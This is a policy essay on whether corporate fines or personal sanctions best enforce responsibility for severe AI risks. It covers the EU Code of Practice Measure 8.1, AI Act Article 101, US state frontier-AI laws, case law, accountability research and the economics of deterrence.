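# Corporate Fines and Personal Sanctions in Enforcing AI Risk Responsibility

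## Who must be made responsible, and who can be fined?

Two ways to enforce rules against a business are corporate fines, which the company pays as a legal person, and personal sanctions, which fall on individuals who run the company or work for it. Both have a long history in banking and competition law, and lawmakers now have to choose between them, or combine them, for the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Some AI laws and codes include a responsibility duty, under which these developers decide who inside the company answers for severe risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. The penalties for breaching this duty mostly fall on the company alone. A head of research who neglects a risk assigned to them may lose their job, but the regulator fines the company.

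The most detailed of these duties is European. The AI Act, the European Union's main statute on AI, puts extra duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model that carries systemic risk. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, as the models behind chatbots do. Its provider is the person or company that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) reprints the Act's definition of systemic risk. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society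 as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the developer to the firms that build on the model.

That is abstract, so the code also names four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; humans losing control of a model; large-scale cyber-attacks; and the manipulation of whole populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the drafters wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would carry these duties.

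The code's glossary defines the last European term, "management body", as a corporate organ under national law with two functions. The executive function is to set strategy and run the company from day to day, and the supervisory function is to oversee the executives. Some countries put both functions in one board, with different people doing each, and others split them between two bodies. The definition fits some AI companies loosely, because the code's examples of executive members include a head of research, who in many companies does not sit on any board.

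The four main personal sanctions are fines, prison, loss of pay and disqualification. Prison requires a criminal conviction, so a prosecutor must prove the offence against that particular person. Loss of pay means that the company withholds a bonus or takes it back, sometimes because a regulator tells it to. A disqualification order bars someone from acting as a director or manager for a set time. Two private arrangements can change who finally pays: indemnification, in which a company covers the legal costs or penalties of its directors and staff, and recourse, in which it claims back from a director a fine that the company has paid.

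### Measure 8.1 of the Code of Practice

Article 55(1) of the AI Act sets out the duties of providers whose models carry systemic risk. CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, counts four: evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. These duties don't specify who inside the company should do the work. Commitment 8 in the code's Safety and Security chapter addresses this, citing Article 55(1) and a recital of the Act as its legal basis.

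The code is voluntary, and providers may prove in some other way that they comply with the Act. CSET expects signatories to have less paperwork and more legal certainty, but the code's objectives state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

Measure 8.1 makes Commitment 8 specific by describing four responsibilities (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance). It requires signatories to allocate them across the levels of the company: the supervisory side of the management body, the executive side, the operational teams and, where they exist, internal and external assurance providers such as auditors. Each company may allocate the work to suit its structure, but the measure also sets out a more exact arrangement. A signatory that follows all of that arrangement, as appropriate for the risks of its models, is presumed to have fulfilled the measure.

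Suppose a company has trained a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in other people's software. The exact arrangement would divide the work as follows.

Oversight of the company's whole process for managing systemic risk goes to a specific committee on the supervisory side, such as a risk or audit committee, or to a suitable independent council or board. That body does not run the tests on the new model.

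Ownership of a risk goes to executives who also run the business activities that create it, and the code's examples are a head of research and a head of product. They manage the assessment of the model, the safeguards on it, and the response if it causes a serious incident. They must also delegate parts of this work to operational managers, who each oversee a research domain or a particular product. In a complex organisation, responsibility can pass down through several levels, so that the manager of a small security-research team is responsible for part of the company's cyber risk.

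At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, is responsible for support and monitoring, including risk assessments. This person must not be responsible for research, product development or any other core activity that may produce systemic risk.

Someone like a head of internal audit is responsible for assurance, which means telling the supervisory side whether the other arrangements are adequate. An audit function supports them, with outside help where appropriate.

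The code probably splits the second and third jobs because neither would be enough alone. If a separate safety department owned the risk, the people with the power to change the model or delay its release would have no formal responsibility for what it does, so the code assigns the risk to them. But a head of product also has strong reasons to want the release, so the code adds another executive with no product to ship. It is unclear whether that executive could hold out against the head of product, and Measure 8.1 gives neither of them a veto over a release. Measure 8.2 helps a little by requiring the management body to oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to everyone with an assigned responsibility. Measure 8.3 adds a duty to promote a healthy risk culture, and its suggested indicators include anonymous staff surveys and the absence of retaliation against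 people who report systemic risks to the authorities.

Responsibility can also be unclear when a risk passes from one executive to another. The code refers to "suitable members" of the executive side, in the plural, and a dangerous capability can arise in research and reach the public through a product. At the handover, the heads of research and product may each reasonably think that the other is responsible for the risk. A careful company would settle this in writing, but the measure does not explicitly require it to.

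Measure 8.1 does not require signatories to name individuals. Each signatory must have a Safety and Security Framework that describes how it manages systemic risk and allocates responsibility. The measure requires the description to cover bodies, members and roles, but a description by job title would satisfy that wording. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, receives the unredacted framework within five business days of its confirmation. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

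Still, a role is usually enough to identify a person. Signatories must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and mitigation, and be able to show them to the AI Office on request. The Commission can also send a provider a request for information under Article 91 of the Act, and could probably use it to ask who was head of research in a given month.

Small and medium-sized enterprises, and the next size up, which the code calls small mid-caps, get lighter terms for three of the four jobs:

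- Oversight may rest mainly with one individual member of the supervisory side, in place of a committee.
- For monitoring, at least one person on the executive side must have the task. The sentence on small firms does not repeat the rule that this person stay out of research and product development, and it seems to relax it.
- For assurance, the supervisory side can assess the arrangements itself from time to time, for example when it approves the company's yearly review of its framework.

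The ownership requirement has no exception. Oddly, the concession on oversight brings a small firm closer to personal responsibility than a large one, because it can leave oversight with a single director instead of the standard committee.

### Article 101 of the AI Act

The fines are set out separately and apply to a different party, the provider of a general-purpose AI model. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission may fine such a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for providers with turnover above EUR 500 million, so one with EUR 10 billion could be fined up to EUR 300 million. Below that threshold, the maximum is EUR 15 million, which is a larger share of turnover for smaller providers, reaching 7.5% for one with EUR 200 million.

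The Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The broadest of the four grounds for a fine is infringing the relevant provisions of the Act. The other three are refusing a request for documents or information, or answering it with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information; failing to carry out a measure the Commission has requested; and denying the Commission access to the model for an evaluation.

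Neither Measure 8.1 nor the code itself is on that list. A signatory with no risk owner at all has broken a voluntary commitment. To fine it, the Commission would have to show that the same failure infringed the Act, most likely the duty in Article 55(1) to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The code becomes relevant when the Commission sets the amount. The Commission must weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, keep the fine proportionate, and take account of commitments the provider has made in a code of practice. Article 101 leaves open whether such a commitment raises or lowers the fine. A provider that signed and tried to comply would presumably pay less, but one that signed and then ignored its own framework might pay more because it had signed.

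Article 101 allows fines only on the provider, not on its directors, managers or employees. An individual could be fined only by being the provider, which is hard to imagine for models that cost this much to train. The fault requirement does not change this. Although a company can be negligent only through what the people in it do or fail to do, Article 101 concerns the provider's negligence and does not oblige the Commission to identify which person was negligent. National law may still hold individuals liable, as Italy's new criminal offence illustrates.

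The Commission has had this fining power only since August 2026, too short a time for a settled practice to form. The procedure also takes time. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The provider can then challenge the fine in the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

### California, New York and Illinois

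In the United States, the same companies are for now governed mostly by state law, though several federal bills are pending. Three states have passed closely similar statutes, and New York and Illinois share their main definitions. A frontier model is a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained or begun to train such a model and that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Catastrophic risk, the rough counterpart of systemic risk, is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

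California came first, with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, the bill requires large frontier developers to publish and implement a frontier AI framework, a document much like the European one. Under Public.Law's text of *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, large frontier developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for them. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that amendments had cut the maximum from $10 million.

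New York softened its law in the same way, but after the governor had signed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amending law on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The first version of the act, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), came closer than anything else in these statutes to directly ordering a developer to put somebody in charge. Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to implement a written safety and security protocol, which was defined as having to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance." A job title might have satisfied this requirement. The developer had to publish the protocol but could redact it to protect employees'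 privacy, so the public might never have learned a name, although the Attorney General could demand a copy with almost no redactions. If the developer designated nobody, it faced a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for a later one. The act provided no penalty for the designated person.

The amendment dropped the clause when it repealed and replaced the whole article, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does not mention senior personnel. A large frontier developer must now describe in its framework how it handles "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". A company could meet that requirement with a committee, an officer or a documented procedure. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, removed the Attorney General's express power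 under the act to seek an injunction, and moved the starting date to 1 January 2027.

The amendment did add one requirement to name people. Every large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, giving the names and contact details of a first, second and third point of contact. The contacts' only duty under the act is to receive inquiries from government, so a developer could name someone in its legal department. The office may not publish the contacts' details.

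Illinois brought back the reference to senior personnel that New York had dropped, but put it in an audit requirement. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in early July 2026. The act repeats New York's phrase about internal governance practices word for word. It also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, which, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out, neither of the other two states does. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for implementation.

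The statute does not explicitly require a developer to designate anyone, but an outside auditor must check the designation, so a developer that has made none can expect questions. The word "empowerment" may be more useful than "designation", since it gives the auditor reason to ask whether the responsible person is able to act. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The report must list the people who worked on the audit and carry the lead auditor's signature, but the statute requires no such list of the developer's own responsible managers. The act takes effect in 2027, and the audits and the framework duty begin in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the penalties as up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for subsequent ones, with the state's Attorney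 General as the only enforcer.

| Law | Responsibility duty | Who pays | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish and implement a frontier AI framework | Large frontier developer | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as first signed | Designate senior personnel responsible for compliance | Large developer | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Describe internal governance practices in the framework | Large frontier developer | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
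| Illinois SB 315 | Describe internal governance practices; outside auditor assesses the designation of senior personnel | The developer | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

For the largest developers, these sums are far below the European ceiling. A company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to 0.01% of it for a first violation in any of the three states, against 3% under Article 101. The American fines apply to each violation and could add up, but matching the European maximum for that company would take 300 violations at $1 million each. New York also penalizes developers $1,000 for each day they fail to file their disclosure statement, which is negligible for a company of that size.

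What a company can be fined for matters as well as how much. In California and New York, a large frontier developer is liable if it fails to comply with its own framework. If the framework says a particular officer must approve every release, the Attorney General can pursue the company for releasing a model without that approval. A framework that only requires "appropriate internal review" gives the Attorney General much less basis for a case. The companies that make the clearest promises are therefore the most exposed to penalties, which discourages companies from assigning responsibility precisely.

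The New York statute defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model, and "person" includes an individual. In principle, then, an individual could owe the penalty, but only one who had trained such a model on their own account and, with affiliates, took in more than $500 million a year. An executive of a developer does not fit that description. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that the act gives private citizens no right to sue over violations and that, unlike SB 53, it expressly lets a developer argue that another person or entity caused the harm. The wording does not exclude the developer's own employees. This defense probably matters little for the act's own penalties, which apply to missing documents, false statements, late incident reports and failures to follow a framework, regardless of who caused the harm.

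New York could require disclosure statements to name the executive responsible for catastrophic risk without passing a new law. The statement must contain whatever information the new office requires, and the office has the power to make rules. Illinois gives its emergency management agency the same control over its own disclosure form. Neither power comes with a penalty for the named executive.

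## Does assigning responsibility matter if only the company can be fined?

A sceptic would answer no. If a head of product neglects a risk that the company has assigned to them, the Commission can fine the company but not the head of product, whose pay and standing may depend on releasing the model. The assignment therefore does not change the executive's incentives. It could even do harm, because a chart of responsibilities may reassure a regulator who would otherwise have asked harder questions. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, the psychologists Tetlock and Mellers describe a similar worry about intelligence agencies, where rules on how analysts should work "can readily ossify into bureaucratic rituals" that mainly keep critics away.

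On the other view, assigning responsibility can work without any personal penalty. It may settle who must act before a failure, leave records of what the company knew, allow the company to discipline its own staff, and help regulators and whistleblowers know whom to approach.

Settling who must act matters most when time is short. If a signatory's model leads to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the Code of Practice (Samwald and colleagues) gives the company two days from learning of the model's involvement to send the AI Office a first report. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. A company that spends a day working out whose job the report is has used half of the shortest deadline. In *AI Governance Is Becoming a Named Accountability*, Noon (2026) draws on his work advising British boards. One of the three gaps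 he sees most often is that an organisation has an AI policy, but nobody can say without checking who answers for a particular system. This is one adviser's impression, and it doesn't show that naming an owner prevents failures. Still, the sceptic overlooks that people sometimes neglect a risk because each of them thinks a colleague is handling it. A clear assignment helps with that even if nobody faces a penalty.

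The same arrangement produces records. If one executive owns a risk and another monitors it, they are likely to exchange dated, written warnings, replies and approvals. The code also requires signatories to keep documentation on serious incidents for at least five years.

Assigning responsibility makes it easier for a company to discipline an executive, because someone who accepted a risk in writing can't later claim that nobody told them about it. The company can point to the assignment when it withholds a bonus or dismisses them. It may not want to, especially if the chief executive approved the same decision.

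The AI Office can see from the unredacted framework which role to ask about a given risk. An employee who finds a problem knows which executive to tell and, if that executive is the problem, which committee to tell instead. Outsiders gain less because the public sees at most a summary. The arguments that assigning responsibility helps with discipline and with identifying contacts rest on the code's wording, and no measured results support them. Case law and experiments provide more evidence about the records and about whether an assignment changes how its holder thinks.

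### What named owners would prove after *Deutsche Wohnen*

EU regulators can probably fine a company without first finding a guilty individual, so records of who was responsible matter less than they would if that were required. The European Court of Justice's *Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin* (2023) concerned a listed property company that indirectly held about 163,000 homes. The group kept tenants' personal data, such as proof of identity and tax and health-insurance details, in an electronic archive. In 2017 the Berlin data protection authority asked the company to erase files that it might no longer need, and the company replied that it could not, for technical and legal reasons. Two years later the authority fined it EUR 14,385,000 for intentionally breaching the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

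A Berlin court dismissed the case. It interpreted German law as allowing an authority to fine a company only for an offence attributable to someone who represented the company or sat on one of its governing bodies. The German government disagreed, arguing that its law already allowed "anonymous" fines. The prosecutor appealed, and the appeal court asked the European Court of Justice whether the GDPR permits such a condition.

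The Court held that an authority can fine a company without first attributing the breach to an identified person, because a company answers for breaches by its managers and by anyone else who acts in the course of its business and on its behalf. Letting countries require such attribution would risk weakening the deterrent effect of the fines. But the authority must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. A company meets that test if it "could not be unaware of the infringing nature of its conduct", even if it didn't realise that it was breaking the GDPR. Its management body need not have taken any action or known about the breach. Clyde & Co's *GDPR fines* (2023), a law firm's note on the case, describes this test as the low threshold of EU antitrust law.

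An authority does not need named owners to attribute the breach to the company, but their records can help it show fault. Another law firm, Heuking (2023), points out that the Court did not explain how to establish a company's intent or negligence separately from the conduct of some individual. An authority could use a dated warning to the executive responsible for the risk as evidence. This is better evidence of what the company knew than the same warning in a junior engineer's chat message, because the company chose that executive to receive such warnings.

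The low threshold limits how much such a record adds. If senior management's ignorance is no defence, an authority could often show negligence without any memo. The memo is more useful for proving that the company acted knowingly, and for how long. The GDPR explicitly lists whether a breach was intentional or negligent as a factor in the size of the fine. Article 101 of the AI Act does not list it separately, though "gravity" would probably cover it.

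Applying any of this to Article 101 is an inference. The judgment interprets the GDPR, which national authorities enforce, and it stopped Germany from adding its own condition. The Commission fines AI providers directly, so that conflict with national law should not arise. The judgment's reasoning likely extends to Article 101, which expressly requires intent or negligence and does not mention an identified individual. The Court also based its statement that management need not have known on an analogy with competition cases that companies had brought against the Commission, which also enforces Article 101. But the Court could still read the AI Act differently.

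Making company fines this easy also has a drawback. If an authority can fine the company without having to find a responsible manager, it may not look for one, and may never learn who ignored the risk.

### Does having to explain oneself improve decisions?

Psychologists have studied accountability for decades, usually as the expectation of having to justify a judgement to somebody. In most experiments on accountability for process, researchers told participants only that someone would interview them about how they had reached their decisions. The participants were in a fairly similar position to an executive who must answer questions but can't be fined. The experiments can therefore test the sceptic's claim, if the claim is that people never change their behaviour without a penalty.

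Research on whether accountability improves judgement has had mixed results. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the literature on when accountability reduces cognitive biases, amplifies them or has no effect. Hall (2015), a later review, cites their work for the finding that it can either reduce or amplify biases. The Atlantic quotes a researcher in the field who found that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement, and that only carefully designed ones do.

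The effect of accountability depends heavily on what people know about their audience. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, explain that people who don't know which procedure their evaluators favour tend to choose the most broadly defensible one, and so think more systematically and even-handedly. People who do know can skip that effort and do whatever the evaluators will accept. Tetlock, in *Accountability*, found a benefit only when people learned, before seeing the evidence, that they would have to answer for their judgement. Demanding an explanation from someone who has already committed to a course can backfire. Tetlock and Mellers cite experiments in which accountability made people more defensive and more willing to put further resources into a failing choice.

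A head of product just before a launch is in nearly the worst position on all these counts. They know the chief executive wants the release, and the company has already spent heavily on the model. They are more likely to look for reasons why the risk is acceptable than to ask whether it is. Assigning responsibility before training begins should work better, particularly if the executive must answer to a committee or an outside evaluator whose opinion they can't predict.

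The problem also occurs among professionals, not just students. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising agency staff in a simulated copy meeting, found that accountability did not always make people emphasise the most accurate information, and could also push them towards information their colleagues would find acceptable. A head of product who feels answerable mainly to the product team might react the same way.

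The other important difference is between accountability for process, which judges how someone reached a decision, and accountability for outcomes, which judges how the decision turned out. The Code of Practice relies mostly on process, such as whether the company ran the assessment, involved the right people and documented its reasons. Early experiments favoured this approach. Patil and colleagues list studies in which process accountability led to better-calibrated probability estimates, more thorough searches for information and less attachment to sunk costs. One explanation is that the stress of answering for results they can't control makes people think more rigidly, whereas a sound procedure lets them feel safe.

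The same chapter gives a good reason to doubt that this carries over to companies. In most of the experiments, participants did not know what their evaluators considered a good process, so they had to think hard about it. Company staff usually do know, because the company has written it down. Accountability for process may then encourage people to follow the approved steps even when they are inadequate, which brings back the sceptic's complaint about paperwork. Later experiments add to the doubt. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, by Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, reports no effect on either measure.

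*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022), a meta-analysis from the University of Haifa, pooled nine laboratory experiments and found no significant difference in performance between outcome and process accountability. The standardised mean difference was −0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.21 to 0.03), where a negative number means outcome accountability did better. The results differed by task complexity. Outcome accountability did better by about half a standard deviation in the six experiments with complex tasks (−0.48), while process accountability did better by almost one standard deviation in the three with simple tasks (0.96).

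That split calls for some caution because results still varied widely within each group, and the meta-analysis classed thinking up ideas for new products as a simple task. Its table also lists the same participant numbers, 207 and 215, for two different experiments, and its total comes to 1,362 people where the text reports 1,080. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) found a compatible pattern, in which process accountability had an advantage in simple tasks that disappeared in more complex ones. But the meta-analysis includes this study, so it isn't independent support.

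If the pattern is real, it poses a difficulty for the code, because judging whether a new model could help someone attack a power grid is a complex task. But accountability for outcomes alone would also work badly, because catastrophes are rare. An executive who made ten releases, each with a 1% chance of disaster, would have about a 90% chance of a clean record, so that record would be weak evidence of good judgement.

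Holding people accountable for both process and outcomes looks more promising. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* found that forecasters in a tournament who answered for both were more accurate than those who answered for process alone, and shared knowledge better than those who answered for outcomes alone. An AI company could try something similar without waiting for a disaster. The code already requires each company's framework to include an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far. A supervisory committee could compare those estimates with what happened and ask the risk owner to explain any that were wrong.

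None of this evidence tests Measure 8.1. All nine experiments in the meta-analysis took place in laboratories, and workplace evidence is thin even on better-studied questions. *A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations* (2026) reported in July 2026 that no earlier field experiment had tested whether accountability reduces discrimination at work. Still, the laboratory experiments count against the strong form of the sceptical answer, since they show that people sometimes think more carefully merely because someone will ask them to explain. The experiments also suggest that an assignment of responsibility is likely to be mere paperwork if nobody asks the holder to explain, or if the holder already knows which answer will please.

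### A release over the chief risk officer's objection

Take the earlier example of a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in other people's software. Its developer has signed the code and has a turnover of EUR 10 billion. The head of product owns the cyber risk and the chief risk officer monitors it. On 1 March the chief risk officer writes that testers got past the model's safeguards within a day, and asks for a month's delay. The company releases the model on 8 March anyway. In May, criminals use it to break into a hospital group's network.

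Before the release, assigning responsibility mainly affects how the company handles the chief risk officer's objection. The code requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market, and a company that finds the risk unacceptable must add safeguards and assess it again. The chief risk officer can't block the release, but because the company gave them the job of assessing risk, it can't easily dismiss their memo as one employee's opinion. The head of product must answer the memo or visibly ignore it, and the chief risk officer knows which board committee to go to next. Without the assignment, the same warning might have come from an engineer, gone to three managers and received no reply. But if the chief executive and the committee are determined to release the model, it comes out on 8 March with or without the assignment.

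The AI Office may not hear of the dispute at this stage. The company normally has to give the Office a report on the model by the time of release, including a justification for accepting the risk, but Measure 8.1 does not require the company to pass on the objection.

Assigning responsibility probably makes the most difference during the investigation. Once the company learns that its model was involved in the hospital breach, it has five days to file a first report. Its final report must analyse the root cause, including any failure of the safeguards. Noon expects investigators to trace who raised the risk, who had oversight and who signed off, and in this case they would know whose files to request. If the Commission asks for the internal assessments and the company deliberately leaves out the memo, it risks a separate fine for incomplete information.

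The memo shows that the company knew about a weakness, but not that it broke the law. The chief risk officer may have been wrong, or the head of product may have replied on 4 March with new tests showing that a fix had worked, in which case the records help the company. If nobody replied, the Commission has good evidence that the company saw the danger and went ahead regardless. Under the reasoning of *Deutsche Wohnen*, the Commission would not need to decide whether the head of product or the chief executive was more to blame.

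The maximum penalty is EUR 300 million whether or not the company assigned the risk to anyone. The assignment can affect only the size of a fine below that maximum, when the European Commission takes the company's commitments under the code into account. The company would point to its signature, its assessment and its independent monitor. The Commission could answer that appointing a monitor and then overruling them without giving reasons makes the breach worse.

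If the unanswered memo raises the fine from EUR 100 million to EUR 150 million, the company pays EUR 50 million more because its chief risk officer did the job properly and put the warning in writing. A cautious lawyer might then advise the next chief risk officer to object by telephone, to avoid leaving a written record. The code discourages this by requiring signatories to keep track of key decisions, but it does not specify whether an overruled objection is part of the decision.

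Neither executive owes the Commission anything. The company could withhold the head of product's bonus, or it could force out the chief risk officer, whose memo made the fine larger. EU whistleblower law may offer the officer some protection. The code offers less, because its example about retaliation concerns people who take information to the authorities, and the chief risk officer wrote only to colleagues.

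## When does a fine on the company fail to change its leaders' decisions?

In the hospital example, the company pays the whole fine and its executives pay nothing. The fine can still influence the executives, because a company that expects to lose more from a breach than it gains has a reason to stop them from committing one, and it controls their bonuses and jobs. Economists and lawyers have worked out when this should succeed, and the ways it can fail need different remedies.

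### The deterrence condition

Most of this work builds on an article by the economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*. He treated an offence as a choice like any other, which people make if they expect to do better by it than by spending their time and money on something else. Call the gain from a breach G, the probability of punishment p and the fine F. The offender gets G for sure and pays F with probability p, so on average they come out ahead by G − pF. If only this average matters to them, the breach stops being worthwhile when

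p × F ≥ G

In *No Soul to Damn*, a law article on punishing corporations, Coffee (1981) gives the example of a company that expects to gain $1 million from an offense and has a 25% chance of being caught. The fine would have to be $4 million just to cancel the expected gain.

The effect of a fine also depends on attitudes to risk. Becker showed that people who dislike risk respond more to a higher fine than to an equal percentage rise in the chance of punishment, while people who like risk respond more to the chance. Coffee cites role-playing experiments in which businesspeople took bigger risks when they decided in small groups, as companies often do, than when they decided alone. He found the result perplexing and thought groups might be more optimistic about avoiding trouble.

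Becker wanted to minimise the total loss to society, including the cost of catching and punishing offenders. Catching them requires investigators and courts, whereas a fine mostly transfers money. If offenders are indifferent to risk, a regulator can therefore deter them more cheaply by catching fewer and fining them more. A legal maximum on fines limits how far a regulator can do this.

Polinsky and Shavell (1993) set out the basic case for making the company pay in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*. If a company must pay for all the harm it causes, it will reward and punish its employees in ways that lead them to reduce the risk, because it wants to pay less. Its prices will also reflect the harm.

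Arlen and Kraakman (1997) add in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* that the company often knows more than the government. It can usually identify the responsible employee more cheaply, and it knows which controls would have stopped them. A court would struggle to tell whether a bonus scheme rewarded good work or profitable misconduct, but a company that expects to pay for the misconduct has a reason to find out.

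A large enough expected fine would give an AI developer's board a reason to restrain both the head of product and the chief executive before a release.

### A $600 million fine and a $2 billion gain

Suppose a developer had a turnover of $20 billion in the financial year before the fine, and would make $2 billion more profit by releasing a model before finishing the risk assessment that the AI Act requires than by waiting. Suppose also that it keeps that profit, pays one fine and suffers no other loss. Article 101 caps the fine at 3% of turnover, which is $600 million.

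Even if the company is certain to be caught and to pay the maximum, it comes out $1.4 billion ahead. More inspectors would not help, because the probability can't rise above 100%. If the chance of a fine is only 50%, the company comes out $1.7 billion ahead on average. To cancel the gain, the fine would have to be much larger:

| Chance of a fine | Fine needed to cancel a $2 billion gain | Share of turnover |
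|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2 billion | 10% |
| 50% | $4 billion | 20% |
| 25% | $8 billion | 40% |
| 10% | $20 billion | 100% |

The result depends heavily on the assumed gain, which equals about five weeks of the company's turnover. The existing ceiling is enough to deter any breach worth less than $600 million if a fine is certain, but only breaches worth less than $150 million if the chance of a fine is 25%. So the ceiling may be high enough for ordinary corner-cutting, such as skipping an outside evaluation to save $5 million, but too low when the company is racing a competitor for a large market. Article 101 also requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", but no fine the European Commission could impose within the ceiling would dissuade a company that stood to gain $2 billion.

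A larger fine fixes this failure, and lawmakers could allow one by raising the ceiling on fines or tying it to the gain from the breach. A personal sanction might also work, though less directly. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992), who studied penalties for environmental damage, argue that prison may be a "second best alternative" where statutory limits keep fines too low, because society has to pay for the prison and loses the prisoner's work. A legislature willing to imprison executives could presumably raise the maximum fine instead. But California and New York both cut their maximum penalties, so raising the ceiling may be politically difficult too.

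### A founder and a salaried manager

Suppose the founder of this company owns 20% of it and their wealth rises and falls with its profits. If the company is certain to be fined $600 million, the founder gains $280 million from the early release (20% of $1.4 billion). If the ceiling were higher and the fine were $3 billion, the company would lose $1 billion overall and the founder would lose $200 million. A large enough corporate fine can therefore deter the founder without any personal penalty.

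A founder's shareholding gives them a share of the company's gains as well as its losses, so it does not by itself make them careful. While the fine is too low to outweigh the gain from breaking the rule, a founder with a large stake has more reason to break it than one with a small stake.

The head of product is a salaried manager with no shares and a $2 million bonus if the model comes out this quarter. The bonus is the same whether the company later pays $600 million or $3 billion. Of course, the company can threaten to punish the manager. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it will hold them responsible, in which case they lose the bonus and another $1 million in pay while they look for a similar job. On average the manager still gains:

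(50% × $2 million) − (50% × $1 million) = $500,000

So the manager favours the release even if it will certainly cost the company $1 billion. A larger corporate fine might make the company watch the manager more closely, but the manager still couldn't lose more than the bonus and the job. If the state also fined the manager in the same cases, a fine above $1 million would make the manager oppose the release, provided that the manager paid it personally.

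Polinsky and Shavell reached the same result with a more general model. In their numerical example, an accident causes $500,000 of harm. Its probability is 4% if an employee is careless and 1% if the employee takes care, which costs the employee $2,000 in effort. Care is worthwhile for society because it cuts the expected harm from $20,000 to $5,000. The most the company can do to punish the employee after an accident is withhold their wages, about $32,000. But care lowers the chance of an accident by only three percentage points, so the employee would need to stand to lose at least $66,667 to justify $2,000 of effort. The employee is therefore careless, even though the company is liable for all the harm.

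They then add a state fine of $100,000 on the employee, who now takes care. The company must pay higher wages to compensate for the risk of the fine, but its total cost per unit of output falls from $50,000 to $38,000 because accidents become rarer. If the law also subtracts the employee's fine from what the company owes, the cost falls to $37,000. Companies might therefore have reason to welcome personal fines on their staff.

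The state can threaten employees with more than an employer can. Polinsky and Shavell point out that courts can jail people who don't pay criminal fines, so offenders will borrow from relatives or sell what they own to pay them. An employer who sues a former employee has to find the assets first. Raising the company's liability above the harm generally doesn't help, because the company is already doing all it can to control its staff. There are two exceptions: a company that sometimes escapes liability should pay more when caught, and a larger penalty may lead a company to pay unusually high wages so that staff have more to lose.

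The model fits an AI company imperfectly. Article 101 requires intent or negligence, whereas the company in the model pays after every accident. Polinsky and Shavell also assumed that few chief executives were worth more than several million dollars, but the founders of some large technology companies are worth far more. A personal fine would have to be at least $280 million to cancel the founder's gain in the example. Prison or disqualification might matter more to someone that rich, since neither can be settled with money.

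Coffee explains why managers under pressure may break a rule even when doing so is plainly bad for the company. In one of his examples, a breach carries a 40% risk of being caught, which the company would consider too high. But the manager faces a 50% chance of dismissal for missing a profit target if they comply, so breaking the rule is the safer choice for them. Arlen and Kraakman cite research by Alexander and Cohen that fits this account. It found that publicly held companies were more likely to commit crimes when their managers owned a smaller stake. This is a correlation, and it provides little evidence about founders whose companies profit from a breach even after paying the fine.

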